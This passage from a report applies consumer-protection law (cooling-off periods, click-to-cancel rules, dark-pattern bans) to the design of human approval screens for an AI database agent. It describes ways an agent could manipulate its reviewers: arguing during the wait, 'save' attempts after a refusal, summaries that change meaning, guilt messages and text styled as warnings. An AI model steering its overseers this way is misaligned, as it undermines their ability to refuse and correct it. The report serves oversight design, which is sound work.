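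The software should ask for confirmation directly and set a deadline for the answer. One reminder is reasonable, since a good request shouldn't fail because the reviewer was briefly away. Repeated reminders would bring back the banks' method of wearing people down until they say yes. American tax preparers are already similarly limited and may ask customers only once for permission to use their tax details for marketing.

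During the wait, the agent should not contact either person about the request. Australian sellers may not bring up the insurance by phone or in person during the four days, but they may still make offers in writing. That seriously restricts a salesperson but would hardly restrict a language model, because writing is what it does best. Under the same rule, the agent could add arguments all night, so the delay would give it more time to persuade them.

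The software should therefore freeze the request when the wait begins. The agent can't edit the text, add reasons or send a related request that mentions it. It also shouldn't start work that would make a refusal look wasteful, such as spending six hours of computing on building the merged database in advance. If a fact changes, for instance because the nightly backup fails, the software can report that from the retailer's own systems.

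Engineers may still have questions during the delay, and ASIC's rule for customers' questions is a good one to copy. If a customer rings to ask about a policy, the seller may answer but may not then offer the policy, and the sale can't close during the four days. In the retailer's system, the agent could answer questions in a window that has no approve button. The engineer would then have to leave the conversation and return to the form at the set time, so that they don't approve just because of the last thing the agent said.

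ASIC also doesn't let sellers get permission for a later call before the wait starts, because they could pressure customers into giving it. An agent might similarly end its request by offering to send an update overnight, and a busy engineer might agree. The software should ignore that agreement and accept only questions the engineer asks after the wait starts.

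## Making refusal as easy as approval

Even when unanswered requests lapse, an engineer who does answer may find it quicker to approve than to refuse. If refusing means writing an explanation, reading a new round of arguments and finding another way to finish the job, the engineer has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the request's merits. Subscriptions are often easier to start than to cancel, and lawmakers in several countries have responded with the principle that cancelling should take no more effort than signing up.

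### The American click-to-cancel rule

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) is the 2010 US law on online subscriptions. *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, sets out the Act's three duties for sellers. (A "negative option" is a deal in which the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to pay.) Sellers must disclose the main terms before they take payment details, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges, though the Act doesn't define "simple".

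In October 2024 the FTC adopted a more exact standard, the click-to-cancel rule, which required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. The rule also covered subscriptions sold offline. A company that signed people up in person could let them cancel in person, but it also had to let them cancel online or by phone (Nieman Lab, 2024).

A federal appeals court struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before it was due to take effect. According to WilmerHale's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC's Click to Cancel Rule*, the FTC had not published the preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives that the law required. The court objected to the procedure and did not decide whether cancelling should be that easy.

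The FTC restarted the rulemaking on 11 March 2026 by asking for public comments. It reported that complaints about such subscriptions had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. The last rule took about five years from this stage, so a new one may be years away, and the FTC may decide to do nothing. ROSCA still applies.

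Some states and cities have gone further. California requires a prominent link, button or ready-made email that ends an online subscription "without engaging any further steps that obstruct or delay" the cancellation (quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Strict to Stricter*). New York City has had its own rule since 1 October 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *No, Stop, Cancel, Unsubscribe* suggests that companies check their compliance by asking, "Does it take more steps to cancel than to sign up?" The same test would suit an approval screen.

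### Cancellation buttons in Germany and the EU

German law prescribes the steps for cancelling a subscription online. Since July 2022, subscription websites have had to provide a cancellation button that is always available and easy to reach. It leads to a page where customers identify themselves and the contract, then end the contract by clicking a second button labelled "cancel now" or something equally clear. The company must confirm the cancellation straight away. If it doesn't provide the buttons properly, its customers can cancel at any time without notice.

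Many companies did not comply with the law at first. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations, vzbv, used a script to check 2,995 websites in November 2022 and found a lawful cancellation button on only 28% of them. By June 2023 the share had risen to 42%, according to vzbv's *Ein Jahr Kündigungsbutton* (2023). The script may have missed some buttons. Staff checked its failures by hand in the first round, but only 50 of them in the second.

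Cancelling could be tedious even on sites that had a cancellation button. vzbv's *Verbraucherprobleme mit dem Kündigungsbutton* (2023) found that 37% of the sites with a button made customers enter details in a form, with eight required fields on average. Some customers, mostly of phone and internet companies, reported having to confirm the cancellation by telephone, where the person who answered tried to talk them out of it.

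Courts have since closed some of these gaps. Bird & Bird's *Germany* reports that a Cologne court ruled in January 2025 against making customers log in before they can reach the cancellation button. Other courts objected to the label "request for termination". A March 2026 ruling found that this label wrongly suggests the company has to agree, according to Taylor Wessing's *Germany two years of cancellation buttons* (2024, since updated).

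Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required a withdrawal button for many contracts that consumers make online. Consumers can use it to undo a new contract during the cooling-off period, whereas the German cancellation button ends a subscription that may have run for years. Heuking's *New cancellation button* (2026) describes the aim as making it as easy to leave a contract as to enter one.

Britain passed a law on subscriptions in 2024. *Staying at the Roach Motel*, a study of news subscriptions by Sheil, Acar and colleagues (2024), reports that the bill provided for consumers to cancel online at any time. Australia passed its own Act in 2026, which takes effect in July 2027.

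### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

In a lawsuit against Amazon, the FTC (2023) described page by page how customers had to cancel Prime, the company's paid membership. Joining took one or two clicks. Leaving through the website took at least six:

1. Find "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in the third column of a menu.
2. Open "Manage Membership".
3. Choose "End Membership", which didn't end the membership but opened the cancellation process.
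4. Scroll past a summary of the benefits used so far, with links to shop, watch films or listen to music, and choose "Continue to Cancel".
5. Turn down an offer to pay annually and choose "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. Pick "End Now", the last of five options on the final page. The others were to get a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, or let it run until the end of the billing period.

Most of the other links and buttons along the way took customers out of the cancellation process without ending their membership. On a phone, the process was eight pages long.

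Amazon called the FTC's allegations false, but its own name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Leaked documents suggest that the process deterred people from cancelling. Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced it, according to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. None of the six steps is difficult, and someone who already knew them could probably finish in a minute or two.

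Amazon had already cut cancellation to two clicks for European customers in July 2022, after consumer groups complained, and it changed the American process in April 2023. In September 2025, shortly after the trial began, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. Amazon also had to let customers cancel by the same method they used to join.

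### What sellers gain when people don't cancel

The best estimate of what sellers gain comes from replaced payment cards. When a card expires or gets lost, the customer usually has to give the new details to each subscription service, so a subscription then ends if the customer does nothing. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used card replacements to study ten large American services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% in the months around a card replacement.

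A general switch to other cards is unlikely to explain the drop, because spending on the new cards soon returned almost to its old level, and spending on petrol and groceries recovered completely. Some customers might still have moved the subscription to another card.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how long people would have stayed if nothing had kept them from cancelling. They used two models because the data fit two explanations. In the first, people forget about their subscription. They consider it in only about 18% of months on average, and cancel if it is no longer worth the price. In this model, forgetting raises a service's revenue by 87% on average, with a range from 14% to 230%. In the second, people always pay attention but keep a subscription they don't want because cancelling is a nuisance, which raises revenue by 120% on average. At the service where forgetting mattered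 most, the subscribers it affected stayed for 14.2 months on average, compared with 3.9 if they had paid full attention.

Both models hold prices and the number of people who sign up fixed, so they can't predict what a new law would do. Einav and colleagues can't tell from the data which explanation is right, though they suspect that forgetting matters more. Axios' *The fight over "click to cancel" isn't over* (2025) reported the range of 14% to more than 200% as the result of making cancellation harder, but those figures come from the model in which people forget.

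The economist Avner Strulov-Shlain, in *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, points out that the remedy depends on why people stay subscribed. An easier exit helps people who find leaving a nuisance. It does little for people who have forgotten they are subscribed. They need a reminder or a subscription that ends by itself. A retailer with an AI agent has both problems, because refusing a request can be a nuisance and people forget the permissions they have already granted.

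### Whether the laws have worked

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these laws led more people to cancel. The German audits counted cancellation buttons, and Amazon's 14% comes from a company making it harder to leave, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens when a law makes it easier.

The study by Sheil and colleagues comes closest to a comparison. In January and February 2023, they took out 67 subscriptions to 34 news sites under invented names from Texas, California, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, then cancelled them. The Wall Street Journal made the Texan customer telephone to cancel but let the Californian cancel online. California law required businesses to offer online cancellation and Texas law didn't, which probably explains the difference. On the other American sites, the two customers had much the same experience. Cancelling took an average of 6.0 clicks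 in Texas and 5.7 in California.

Half a year after the cancellation button became compulsory in Germany, customers needed an average of 5.1 clicks to leave German sites, compared with 4.9 for Dutch sites, which had no such law. Only three of the eight German sites let customers finish with one more click after pressing the button. Germany had the smallest gap between joining and leaving, at one click, but mainly because joining took longer there. With so few sites per country, small differences mean little, and counting clicks doesn't measure how confusing each page is. Still, the German result shows that a company can meet a test of equal effort without making it easier to leave.

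### What a no costs the engineer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that reviewers be able to override a system or stop it, but it doesn't compare the effort with that of letting the system carry on. The retailer can make this comparison by counting steps and minutes. Suppose its approval software requires a reason for every refusal and lets the agent reply. After the engineer has read the request for write access, the two answers might cost this much:

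| Step | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Write a reason in a required box | – | 3 minutes |
| Read the agent's reply and refuse again | – | 4 minutes |
| Work out what the agent should do instead | – | 8 minutes |
| Warn the marketing team that some customers will get two catalogues | – | 5 minutes |
| **Total** | **1 step, 5 seconds** | **5 steps, about 20 minutes** |

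The times are guesses, and the retailer should measure its own. On these figures, an engineer who refuses three of the day's sixty requests spends an hour on those three and less than five minutes approving the other 57. That difference can affect the engineer's decisions even if the agent says nothing persuasive.

The second and third rows have direct counterparts in subscription cancellations. The required box corresponds to an exit survey. Almost every American news site in the study by Sheil and colleagues showed departing customers such a survey, usually with no way to skip it. The agent's reply corresponds to what the industry calls a "save", an attempt to keep a customer who has asked to leave. About 78% of the American sites made such an offer.

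The last two rows take up most of the time and have no real counterpart in consumer law. People who cancel a newspaper have nothing more to do, but an engineer who refuses a request still has 4,100 duplicate records to deal with and a catalogue that goes out at six. A manager may also ask why the job has stopped, while nobody asks why an approval went through. If the retailer only equalises the number of clicks, most of the difference between refusing and approving will remain.

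### Redesigning the two answers

**The agent should have a plan for refusal.** The request form should include a line on what the agent will do if the engineer refuses. In this case, the agent can use the read access it already has to make a mailing list without duplicates, which the retailer needs to avoid sending anyone two catalogues. The merge can wait until next week. The person who sets up the job should write this line, or at least check it, because the agent might describe every refusal as a dead end. If there is no alternative, the software can give the agent its next task.

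This also removes most of the pressure of the six o'clock deadline. A wrong match might still keep a customer from getting a catalogue, but nobody would lose an order history.

**A refusal should need only a short reason.** Reasons are useful to the people who maintain the agent and to colleagues who see a similar request later, but requiring them only for refusals makes refusing more work than approving. The engineer could pick from a short list, such as "too much access", "wrong action", "can't check this" and "not now", and add an optional comment. If the retailer needs more detail, it can ask once a week about a few past approvals and refusals, when the answers can no longer affect those decisions.

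A refusal should take effect at once, without a manager's agreement or a confirmation call. Likewise, under the German rulings on "request for termination", customers are giving notice and don't need permission to leave.

**The retailer should not allow saves.** A save is an attempt to keep a customer who wants to cancel. Hudson Cook's *Keeping Your Eye on the Ball* reports that New York State lets a company make a counteroffer, while California allows only one attempt, according to Venable's *California Amends Autorenewal Law* (2024). The FTC is now asking whether saves are unfair in themselves. A discount can benefit the customer, and the company loses money if the customer leaves. Neither reason applies to an agent whose request is refused, so the retailer can be stricter than California and keep the rule that a refusal closes the request.

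If the agent has a narrower version of its request, it should include that on the original form. The engineer can then choose between full access, access to the 4,100 pairs until six, and no access, without a second round. The software should list the narrowest option first, so that it doesn't seem more reasonable just because the engineer has already read the largest.

**Ask for some work before a serious yes.** The extra effort should go into checking the request. For write access, the engineer could open three of the pairs, which the software picks at random, and then set which records the agent may change and until when. The count now looks like this:

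| Step | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Open three pairs of records | 2 minutes | – |
| Set the limits on access | 20 seconds | – |
| Press the button | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Pick a reason from a list | – | 10 seconds |
| **Total** | **3 steps, about 2½ minutes** | **2 steps, 15 seconds** |

Refusing is now quicker than approving, which the legal principle allows. The click-to-cancel rule would have required canceling to be at least as easy as signing up, and it set no limit on how much easier it could be. For minor requests, such as reading one more log file, a single click is enough for either answer. When doing nothing is dangerous, as with a stolen login, the quick answer should be the one that stops the damage.

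### Withdrawing access that the agent already has

The engineer gave the agent read access that morning with no expiry date. Like a subscription, this kind of permission continues until somebody cancels it, and the engineer may have forgotten about it by lunchtime. A refusal button doesn't help here, because the agent has no reason to ask again for access it already has.

Since forgetting is probably the larger problem, most permissions should end with the job. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose again every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue sellers gain from inertia. An agent's jobs last hours or days, so the retailer can use much shorter periods. Any permission that must outlast a job should come up for renewal on a fixed date, with a note of how often the agent has used it.

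The engineer also needs a quick way to withdraw access early. The approval screen could list everything the agent may currently do, with a button beside each item to end that permission. Few engineers will bother if they have to open a separate administration tool, log in again and find the right page, and the German courts have ruled against this kind of detour. Anyone on the team should be able to end a permission alone, even if granting it takes two people.

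Stopping an agent halfway through a merge can itself do damage, for example if the agent has moved a customer's orders but hasn't yet deleted the old record. So the software should process each pair of records as a unit that it either completes or reverses. The engineer then has one less reason to hesitate before pressing the button, because they don't have to work out whether it's a safe moment to stop.

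### Would easy refusals be lazy ones?

If refusing takes 15 seconds and approving takes two and a half minutes, a tired engineer can clear the queue fastest by refusing everything. The retailer would then have careless refusals instead of careless approvals, and its agent would get little done.

The research on subscriptions can't settle this. People who cancel by mistake mostly harm themselves and can sign up again, while an engineer who refuses a good request makes other people wait. Easier cancellation may hurt other subscribers too. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that a company that earns less from forgetful customers may raise the price for loyal ones if they are not very sensitive to price. Nobody has tested this prediction on a real cancellation law, but the retailer should expect extra refusals to burden someone, most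 likely the teams that rely on the agent's work.

Making refusals tedious is a poor way to prevent mistaken ones. A required box to fill in and a second round of argument discourage anyone short of time from refusing, whether or not they are right to refuse. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, the problem was too many approvals, so a longer form for refusals would hardly have helped.

The two mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the retailer $20 in delay and a wrongful approval costs $20,000. Making refusal easier is then worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 1,000 wrongful refusals for each wrongful approval it prevents. If a wrongful approval costs only $500 to repair, the limit falls to 25, which is a good reason to keep approval as quick as refusal for minor requests.

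Wrongful refusals are also easier to notice. The duplicates are still there the next day, and somebody in marketing will complain, whereas a faulty merge can go unnoticed for weeks. To catch the ones nobody complains about, a colleague could check a few random refusals each week, along with the approvals that already get a second look.

If refusals rise sharply, the reasons on the list will help explain why. Many refusals marked "can't check this" suggest that the form lacks a fact the engineers need. If many are marked "too much access", the agent keeps asking for more than the job requires, and the refusals are probably right. If most are marked "not now", the engineers have too many requests, and the retailer should reduce the number before making refusal any harder.

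## Removing manipulative design from what the reviewer sees

Even when refusing is quick, the approval screen can steer the engineer towards approving. For example, the approve button might be bright green and the refusal a grey link, with a box labelled "apply to all later requests in this job" already ticked and a clock counting down to six. None of this changes the facts of the request, and the designer may only have wanted a tidy page. Laws on dark patterns cover features like these, and research on cookie banners gives some idea of whether they work.

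### Lists of forbidden designs and general tests

Lawmakers can ban dark patterns by listing particular designs, such as a pre-ticked box for an extra product, or by writing a general test based on a design's effect on people's choices. A company can easily check its pages against a list, but any design that isn't on it stays legal. A general test covers designs nobody has invented yet, but companies can't be sure what it forbids until courts have decided some cases.

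Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act sets a general test for online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. A platform's design must not deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article also names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: making one choice more prominent than another, asking again after the user has decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join. It has a large gap, however, because it doesn't apply to practices that the EU's older consumer law or its data protection law already covers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

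California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the law's regulations, the company's intent alone doesn't decide whether an interface is a dark pattern. The regulations also require "symmetry in choice", which means that the more private option can't take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. For example, they rule out a banner that offers only "Accept all" and "More information", because it has no equivalent option to decline. They also rule out a choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later".

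Jacobson's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament* explains that Australia's general ban covers conduct that both manipulates consumers and causes, or is likely to cause, financial or other detriment to them. Financial services are exempt for now. The Australian Treasury's *Banning unfair trading tricks and traps* (2026) lists the tactics the government had in mind, including "sheer consumer exhaustion", which is close to approval fatigue. The ban isn't in force yet, so no court has had to decide what counts as manipulation.

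None of these laws protects the retailer's engineer, who is an employee and not a consumer, but the retailer can borrow their wording for its own rules. California's wording is the most useful for AI review because it is based on a design's effect, and both a screen and a model can steer people without anyone intending it.

### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission wants to close the gap in Article 25 with its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which it proposed on 11 November. The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have not yet taken positions on it. If they adopt it as it stands, companies will have to comply 12 months after it enters into force.

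The proposal uses both methods. Its general test has almost the same wording as Article 25 but would apply to every trader with an online interface. Its blacklist covers designs that are unfair in all circumstances. *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (Euronews, 2026) reports ten of them, and *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups as examples. The Commission could add to the list without going back to the legislature.

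In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point to a further rule against circumvention, which bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. They criticise the proposal for letting the Commission update only the digital part of the blacklist, although the blacklist also covers offline practices.

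The proposal also covers AI agents that ask for approval, but only those that shop for consumers. According to Dolejš's Czech trade press report, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, consumers would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every contract the agent proposes, only some kinds, or none. The agent would also have to state the basic facts, including the price and who the seller is, each time before it asks for approval. This requirement is a short legal version of the fixed form that the retailer would use for its agent's requests.

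Campaigners think the proposal still leaves users with too much responsibility for protecting themselves, as Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The same objection applies to a review process that gives engineers a page of settings, since the people in Yan's experiment who wrote their own permission rules ended up less protected.

### What dark patterns do to people's choices

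*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021, Journal of Legal Analysis) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, about 2,000 American adults filled in a survey on privacy and then received what they believed was a real offer of a paid data protection plan. The control group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted.

A second group saw mild dark patterns. The screen labelled acceptance as "recommended" and put the refusal behind a link to other options. People who followed the link had to choose a sentence saying they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. In this group, 25.8% accepted. A third group saw aggressive patterns. Anyone who tried to decline also had to sit through several timed screens about identity theft that they could not skip, and then answer a confusingly worded final question. In this group, 41.9% accepted.

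People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns. Engineers may therefore resist them better than the average shopper, although the experiment didn't test people who were tired or had sixty such decisions to make. Aggressive patterns made people angry but mild ones didn't, so the retailer can't assume that its engineers will complain about a screen that steers them.

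About as many participants accepted the plan at $8.99 a month as at $2.99. In a second experiment with almost 4,000 people, charging $38.99 instead of $8.99 also had little effect when dark patterns were present. If the stakes of an approval affect people the way price did, a screen that steers them will get a dangerous request approved about as easily as a harmless one. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was reviewing risky requests.

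The second experiment also tested individual patterns. Hiding important information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Messages telling people to act now did not increase sales, which is surprising because salespeople use false deadlines so often. A web page's claim that an offer is about to end may be easy to ignore. The engineer's deadline is harder to dismiss because the catalogue really does go out at six.

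*Research into Potentially Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (Alma Economics, 2024), a study commissioned by the UK government, tested preset choices on 5,889 people in a simulated online shop. Some had to choose a delivery option or a protection plan themselves, while for others the shop had already selected the more expensive option. People given the preset were 60% more likely to end up with the expensive plan and 70% more likely to end up with the expensive delivery, and they spent 12% less time on the purchase.

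Making the expensive option look preselected without actually preselecting it, for example through formatting, had no effect on what people chose. So the retailer should remove actual presets before it changes colours. People who noticed the preset were 31% less likely to keep the expensive option than people who didn't, though they may have been generally more careful shoppers.

Presets aren't always harmful. Alma Economics also checked 558 popular British shopping sites and apps, and about 64% of the presets it found led to an option that was cheaper than the alternatives or cost about the same. It advised the government to keep watching the practice but saw no immediate need to intervene. The retailer can likewise preset the narrowest access and the shortest duration.

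### Whether banning them works

These experiments show that dark patterns influence people. A ban may still not help, because companies could ignore it or switch to another design. The best evidence on whether bans work comes from cookie banners. Under EU data protection law, refusing tracking must be as easy as accepting it, but for years most banners had no button for refusing.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 European websites between 2018 and 2024. The share of banners with a "reject all" button, the study's measure of compliance, rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. Compliance was higher in countries where the regulator gave clear guidance and took action against companies. In December 2021, for example, the French regulator penalised Google and Meta for not offering a reject button beside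 the accept button, and Google then changed its banner across the EU.

This is a correlation, and one of the researchers works for the French regulator. The software found only about half the banners that people found by hand, and it missed some that broke the rules. But the rise is too large for these faults to explain. Even so, more than two-thirds of banners still lacked the button six years after the law took effect.

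The improvement came mainly from website owners. Many of them use a ready-made banner from a specialist supplier, and Dimova and colleagues found that these suppliers did little to raise compliance. One popular supplier's banners had a reject button on 55% of pages, while another's had one on only 13%. A retailer that rents its approval software should therefore do its own check of the standard screen.

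Putting a reject button on a consent banner makes people more likely to refuse. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 20 million responses to one supplier's banners. Over 60% of people refused when they could do so with one click, but about 90% accepted when refusing took more than one. The supplier provided the data and two of the researchers, and the comparison is partly between countries, whose users may differ. But *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that removing the refusal option from the first page has a similar effect, raising acceptance by 20 to 30 percentage points.

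So enforcement seems to produce more reject buttons, and reject buttons lead to more refusals. These findings come from different studies, so the size of a ban's effect on people's choices remains uncertain. Adding a reject button is much easier for the retailer than for a regulator, because the retailer can change its own screen.

Jha and colleagues concluded that most people wanted to get rid of the banner and took the quickest way to do it. Making the "no" button as prominent as the "yes" button stopped the design from pushing them towards yes, but it didn't make them think. A tired engineer with two equal buttons may be just as careless, even if the design no longer biases them towards approval. The retailer still needs the limits on the number of requests and the checks before serious approvals.

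Some websites also ignored the visitor's answer. More than half of the sites that used a banner supplier installed third-party cookies from possible tracking services before the visitor agreed to anything. To test that a refusal blocks the agent, the retailer should refuse a harmless request and check whether the agent can still carry it out.

### Manipulative habits in a model's own words

An AI model can steer people through its answers alone. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 chatbots from five companies with 660 prompts designed to bring out six manipulative habits, including favouring the developer's own products, trying to keep the user talking, and flattery. Other language models judged the answers and found at least one of these habits in 48% of conversations on average.

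The most common was "sneaking", which appeared in 79% of the conversations that tested for it. A model sneaks when it changes the meaning of a text it was asked to summarise or rephrase. This pattern matters most for reviewers, who often read a model's summary instead of the original. If the agent says a command "tidies" records when it deletes them, the engineer unknowingly approves a deletion.

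These figures are evidence that such habits can turn up without anyone writing them into the interface, and that they vary a great deal between models, with averages ranging from about 30% to about 60%. They don't show how often current models do this in ordinary work, because the models tested are now about two years old and the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In roughly four out of ten, the app answered with a manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, such messages led people to write up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity and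 anger rather than greater enjoyment. One of the six apps never used these messages, so a chatbot can work without them.

A database agent can't appeal to friendship, but it can respond to a refusal with a message regretting that four hours of work will be wasted. People may reply even if the message annoys them, and each reply gives the model another chance to argue. This is another reason a refusal should close the request.

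Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion doesn't have to be the system's objective. The Commission's guidelines on the ban mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance because they earn it good ratings from people.

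The ban requires significant harm, which makes it too narrow for everyday review. It might cover an agent that manipulated an official into stopping somebody's benefits, but it would hardly cover the loss of a few order histories or a slightly loaded summary. The organisation therefore has to set its own standard for most requests.

### The approval screen

The retailer should write the reviewer's screen itself and let the agent supply only the few facts that the retailer's own systems can't. The retailer can then check the screen against a list of manipulative designs, much as a shop would check its website against the EU's proposed blacklist.

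| What the engineer sees now | What to show instead |
|---|---|
| A green "Approve" button and a grey "Refuse" link | Two buttons of the same size and colour, labelled "Allow changes to these 4,100 pairs" and "Keep read access only" |
| A ticked box: "Apply to all later requests in this job" | No such box |
| Access already set to "all records", with no end date | The narrowest access that could do the job, ending with the job |
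| A countdown to six o'clock | "Catalogue goes out at 18:00", taken from the marketing calendar |
| "97% of requests like this get approved" | Nothing |
| "Are you sure? The job will remain unfinished." | Nothing; the refusal takes effect |
| "Tidy up the customer table" | The exact command, with a plain description from the retailer's own template |

The labels in the first row prevent the confusion that trick questions exploit. "OK" and "Cancel" are poor labels, because "Cancel" could mean refusing the request, stopping the whole job or closing the window. The buttons should look alike even when saying yes takes more work, such as opening a few records first.

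If the screen preselects the narrowest access, an engineer may accept it without reading it, just as the British shoppers hurried when the shop had already chosen for them. That mistake usually does little harm, since the agent will ask for more access if it needs it. For an action that nobody can undo, the screen should have no preset, so that the engineer has to enter the limits.

The screen should mention a deadline only if the retailer has confirmed it. Luguri and Strahilevitz's result on "act now" messages suggests that this rule may prevent fewer mistakes than the rules on presets and hidden information. But it takes almost no effort to follow, and it keeps out a claim the engineer can't quickly check.

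Where the agent does write something, such as an answer to a question, the software should display it as plain text in a box marked as the agent's words. Otherwise the agent could add a red warning sign, a link or a line that looks like a message from the security team. It could do this without intending to deceive, because a model trained on millions of web pages may imitate how warnings usually look.

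A template's standard description can be wrong for an unusual request, and a bland screen makes every request look equally routine. The retailer should highlight only what makes a request riskier than usual, such as a missing backup. It must apply the same rule to every request, so that neither the agent nor a manager who wants the job done can choose what to emphasise.

### A general test for the agent's wording

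A list works for the screen because the screen stays the same, so one check covers every engineer who uses it. An agent writes new text for each request, so nobody has checked the sentence the engineer is reading. The agent can also apply pressure without using banned wording. If the retailer bans "urgent", the agent can write that the window closes at six, and if the retailer bans any mention of time, the agent can describe the disappointed customers.

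Human designers also switch to designs the rules don't yet cover. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reports that most websites quickly drop a banner design once there is a ruling against it, while questionable designs not yet ruled on, such as banners with an ambiguous "close" button, can spread. It also found that 6.3% of EU websites now make visitors either accept tracking or pay, up from 0.7% in the first count.

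The retailer therefore needs a general test for the text. California's law suggests testing whether the wording makes engineers approve requests that they would refuse if they had the same facts in plain form. To measure this, the retailer can take old requests for which it now knows the right answer and randomly assign engineers to see either the form alone or the form with the agent's text. Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed similar comparisons for deciding which dark patterns should be illegal.

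Suppose the retailer has 100 requests that deserved approval and 100 that deserved refusal, and tries the text of two models.

| What engineers see | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| The form only | 80 | 10 |
| The form and model A's text | 92 | 8 |
| The form and model B's text | 92 | 25 |

Each model's text leads engineers to approve 12 more good requests. Model A's text also helps them spot bad requests, so it apparently contains useful reasons. Model B's text makes them more likely to approve any request, good or bad. A retailer that counted only approvals of good requests would rate the two models equally. If a wrongful refusal costs $20 and a wrongful approval costs $20,000, model B's text saves $240 on good requests but adds $300,000 in losses from bad ones.

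Small differences in this test, such as the one between 10 and 8, could easily be due to chance, and a small company may not have 200 old requests with known answers. Engineers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual. The result applies only to the model and instructions the retailer tested, so the test would need to be repeated after an update to either.

A smaller company can get some of the same information from its normal work. If engineers record a first answer to serious requests before they read the agent's reasons, the software can count how often they switch from no to yes afterward, and how many of those approvals later prove wrong. This count will probably understate the influence of the reasons, because people tend to stick to an answer they have written down. If many of the changed answers were mistakes, the company should stop showing the agent's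 reasons for that kind of request.

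## Warning the reviewer or providing an independent adviser

Even with a plain screen and a fixed form, the engineer hears only one side of the case. The retailer could add a warning that the agent's text may be one-sided, or a second opinion from someone who gains nothing from approval. Both look cheap to add. Lawmakers have relied much more on warnings, which ban nothing and cost sellers little, but there is better evidence that advisers work.

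### Why people ignore warnings

American mortgage lenders must give borrowers a statement of the loan's terms. Many borrowers who defaulted around the 2008 financial crisis said they hadn't known what their payments would be, although they had almost certainly received this statement. *Can Cost-Benefit Analysis Help Consumer Protection Laws?* (Sovern, 2014) cites a survey of mortgage brokers that raises serious doubts about how much borrowers used the statement. Lenders could hand over the final version as late as the closing, when the borrower had little chance to look for another loan.

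A notice usually helps only people who read it and act on it, whereas a ban on lying to debtors protects even those who have never heard of the ban. Some notices can also help people who ignore them. Some studies found that restaurants became cleaner when they had to post hygiene grades at the door, though another study found no improvement in New Yorkers' health. Sovern also warns that a useless notice can do harm, because lawmakers who think they have solved a problem stop looking for a better solution. A retailer that prints "AI can make mistakes" above every request may likewise conclude that it has dealt with oversight.

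Reading a warning may not help either. Mercer and Taha (2015), in *Unintended Consequences*, tested warnings about mail-in rebates, partial refunds that buyers have to claim after the purchase. Many people buy a product because of the rebate and then never claim it. One warning said that only about 30% of buyers claim such rebates. Another said that people overestimate their chances of claiming because they don't expect to forget or put it off. Neither warning made the 549 participants less willing to buy, and both seem to have made them more willing.

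Mercer and Taha suggest that the warnings failed because they described the average buyer, and most people think they are better than average. If the retailer told its engineers how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, many of the engineers would probably conclude that the testers were careless. Article 14 of the AI Act has the same weakness where it relies on reviewers staying aware of automation bias.

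Some notices do seem to help, such as a spoken reminder of the right to cancel or the information British dealers had to give about gap insurance. Both gave people something specific to do or check.

### When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest

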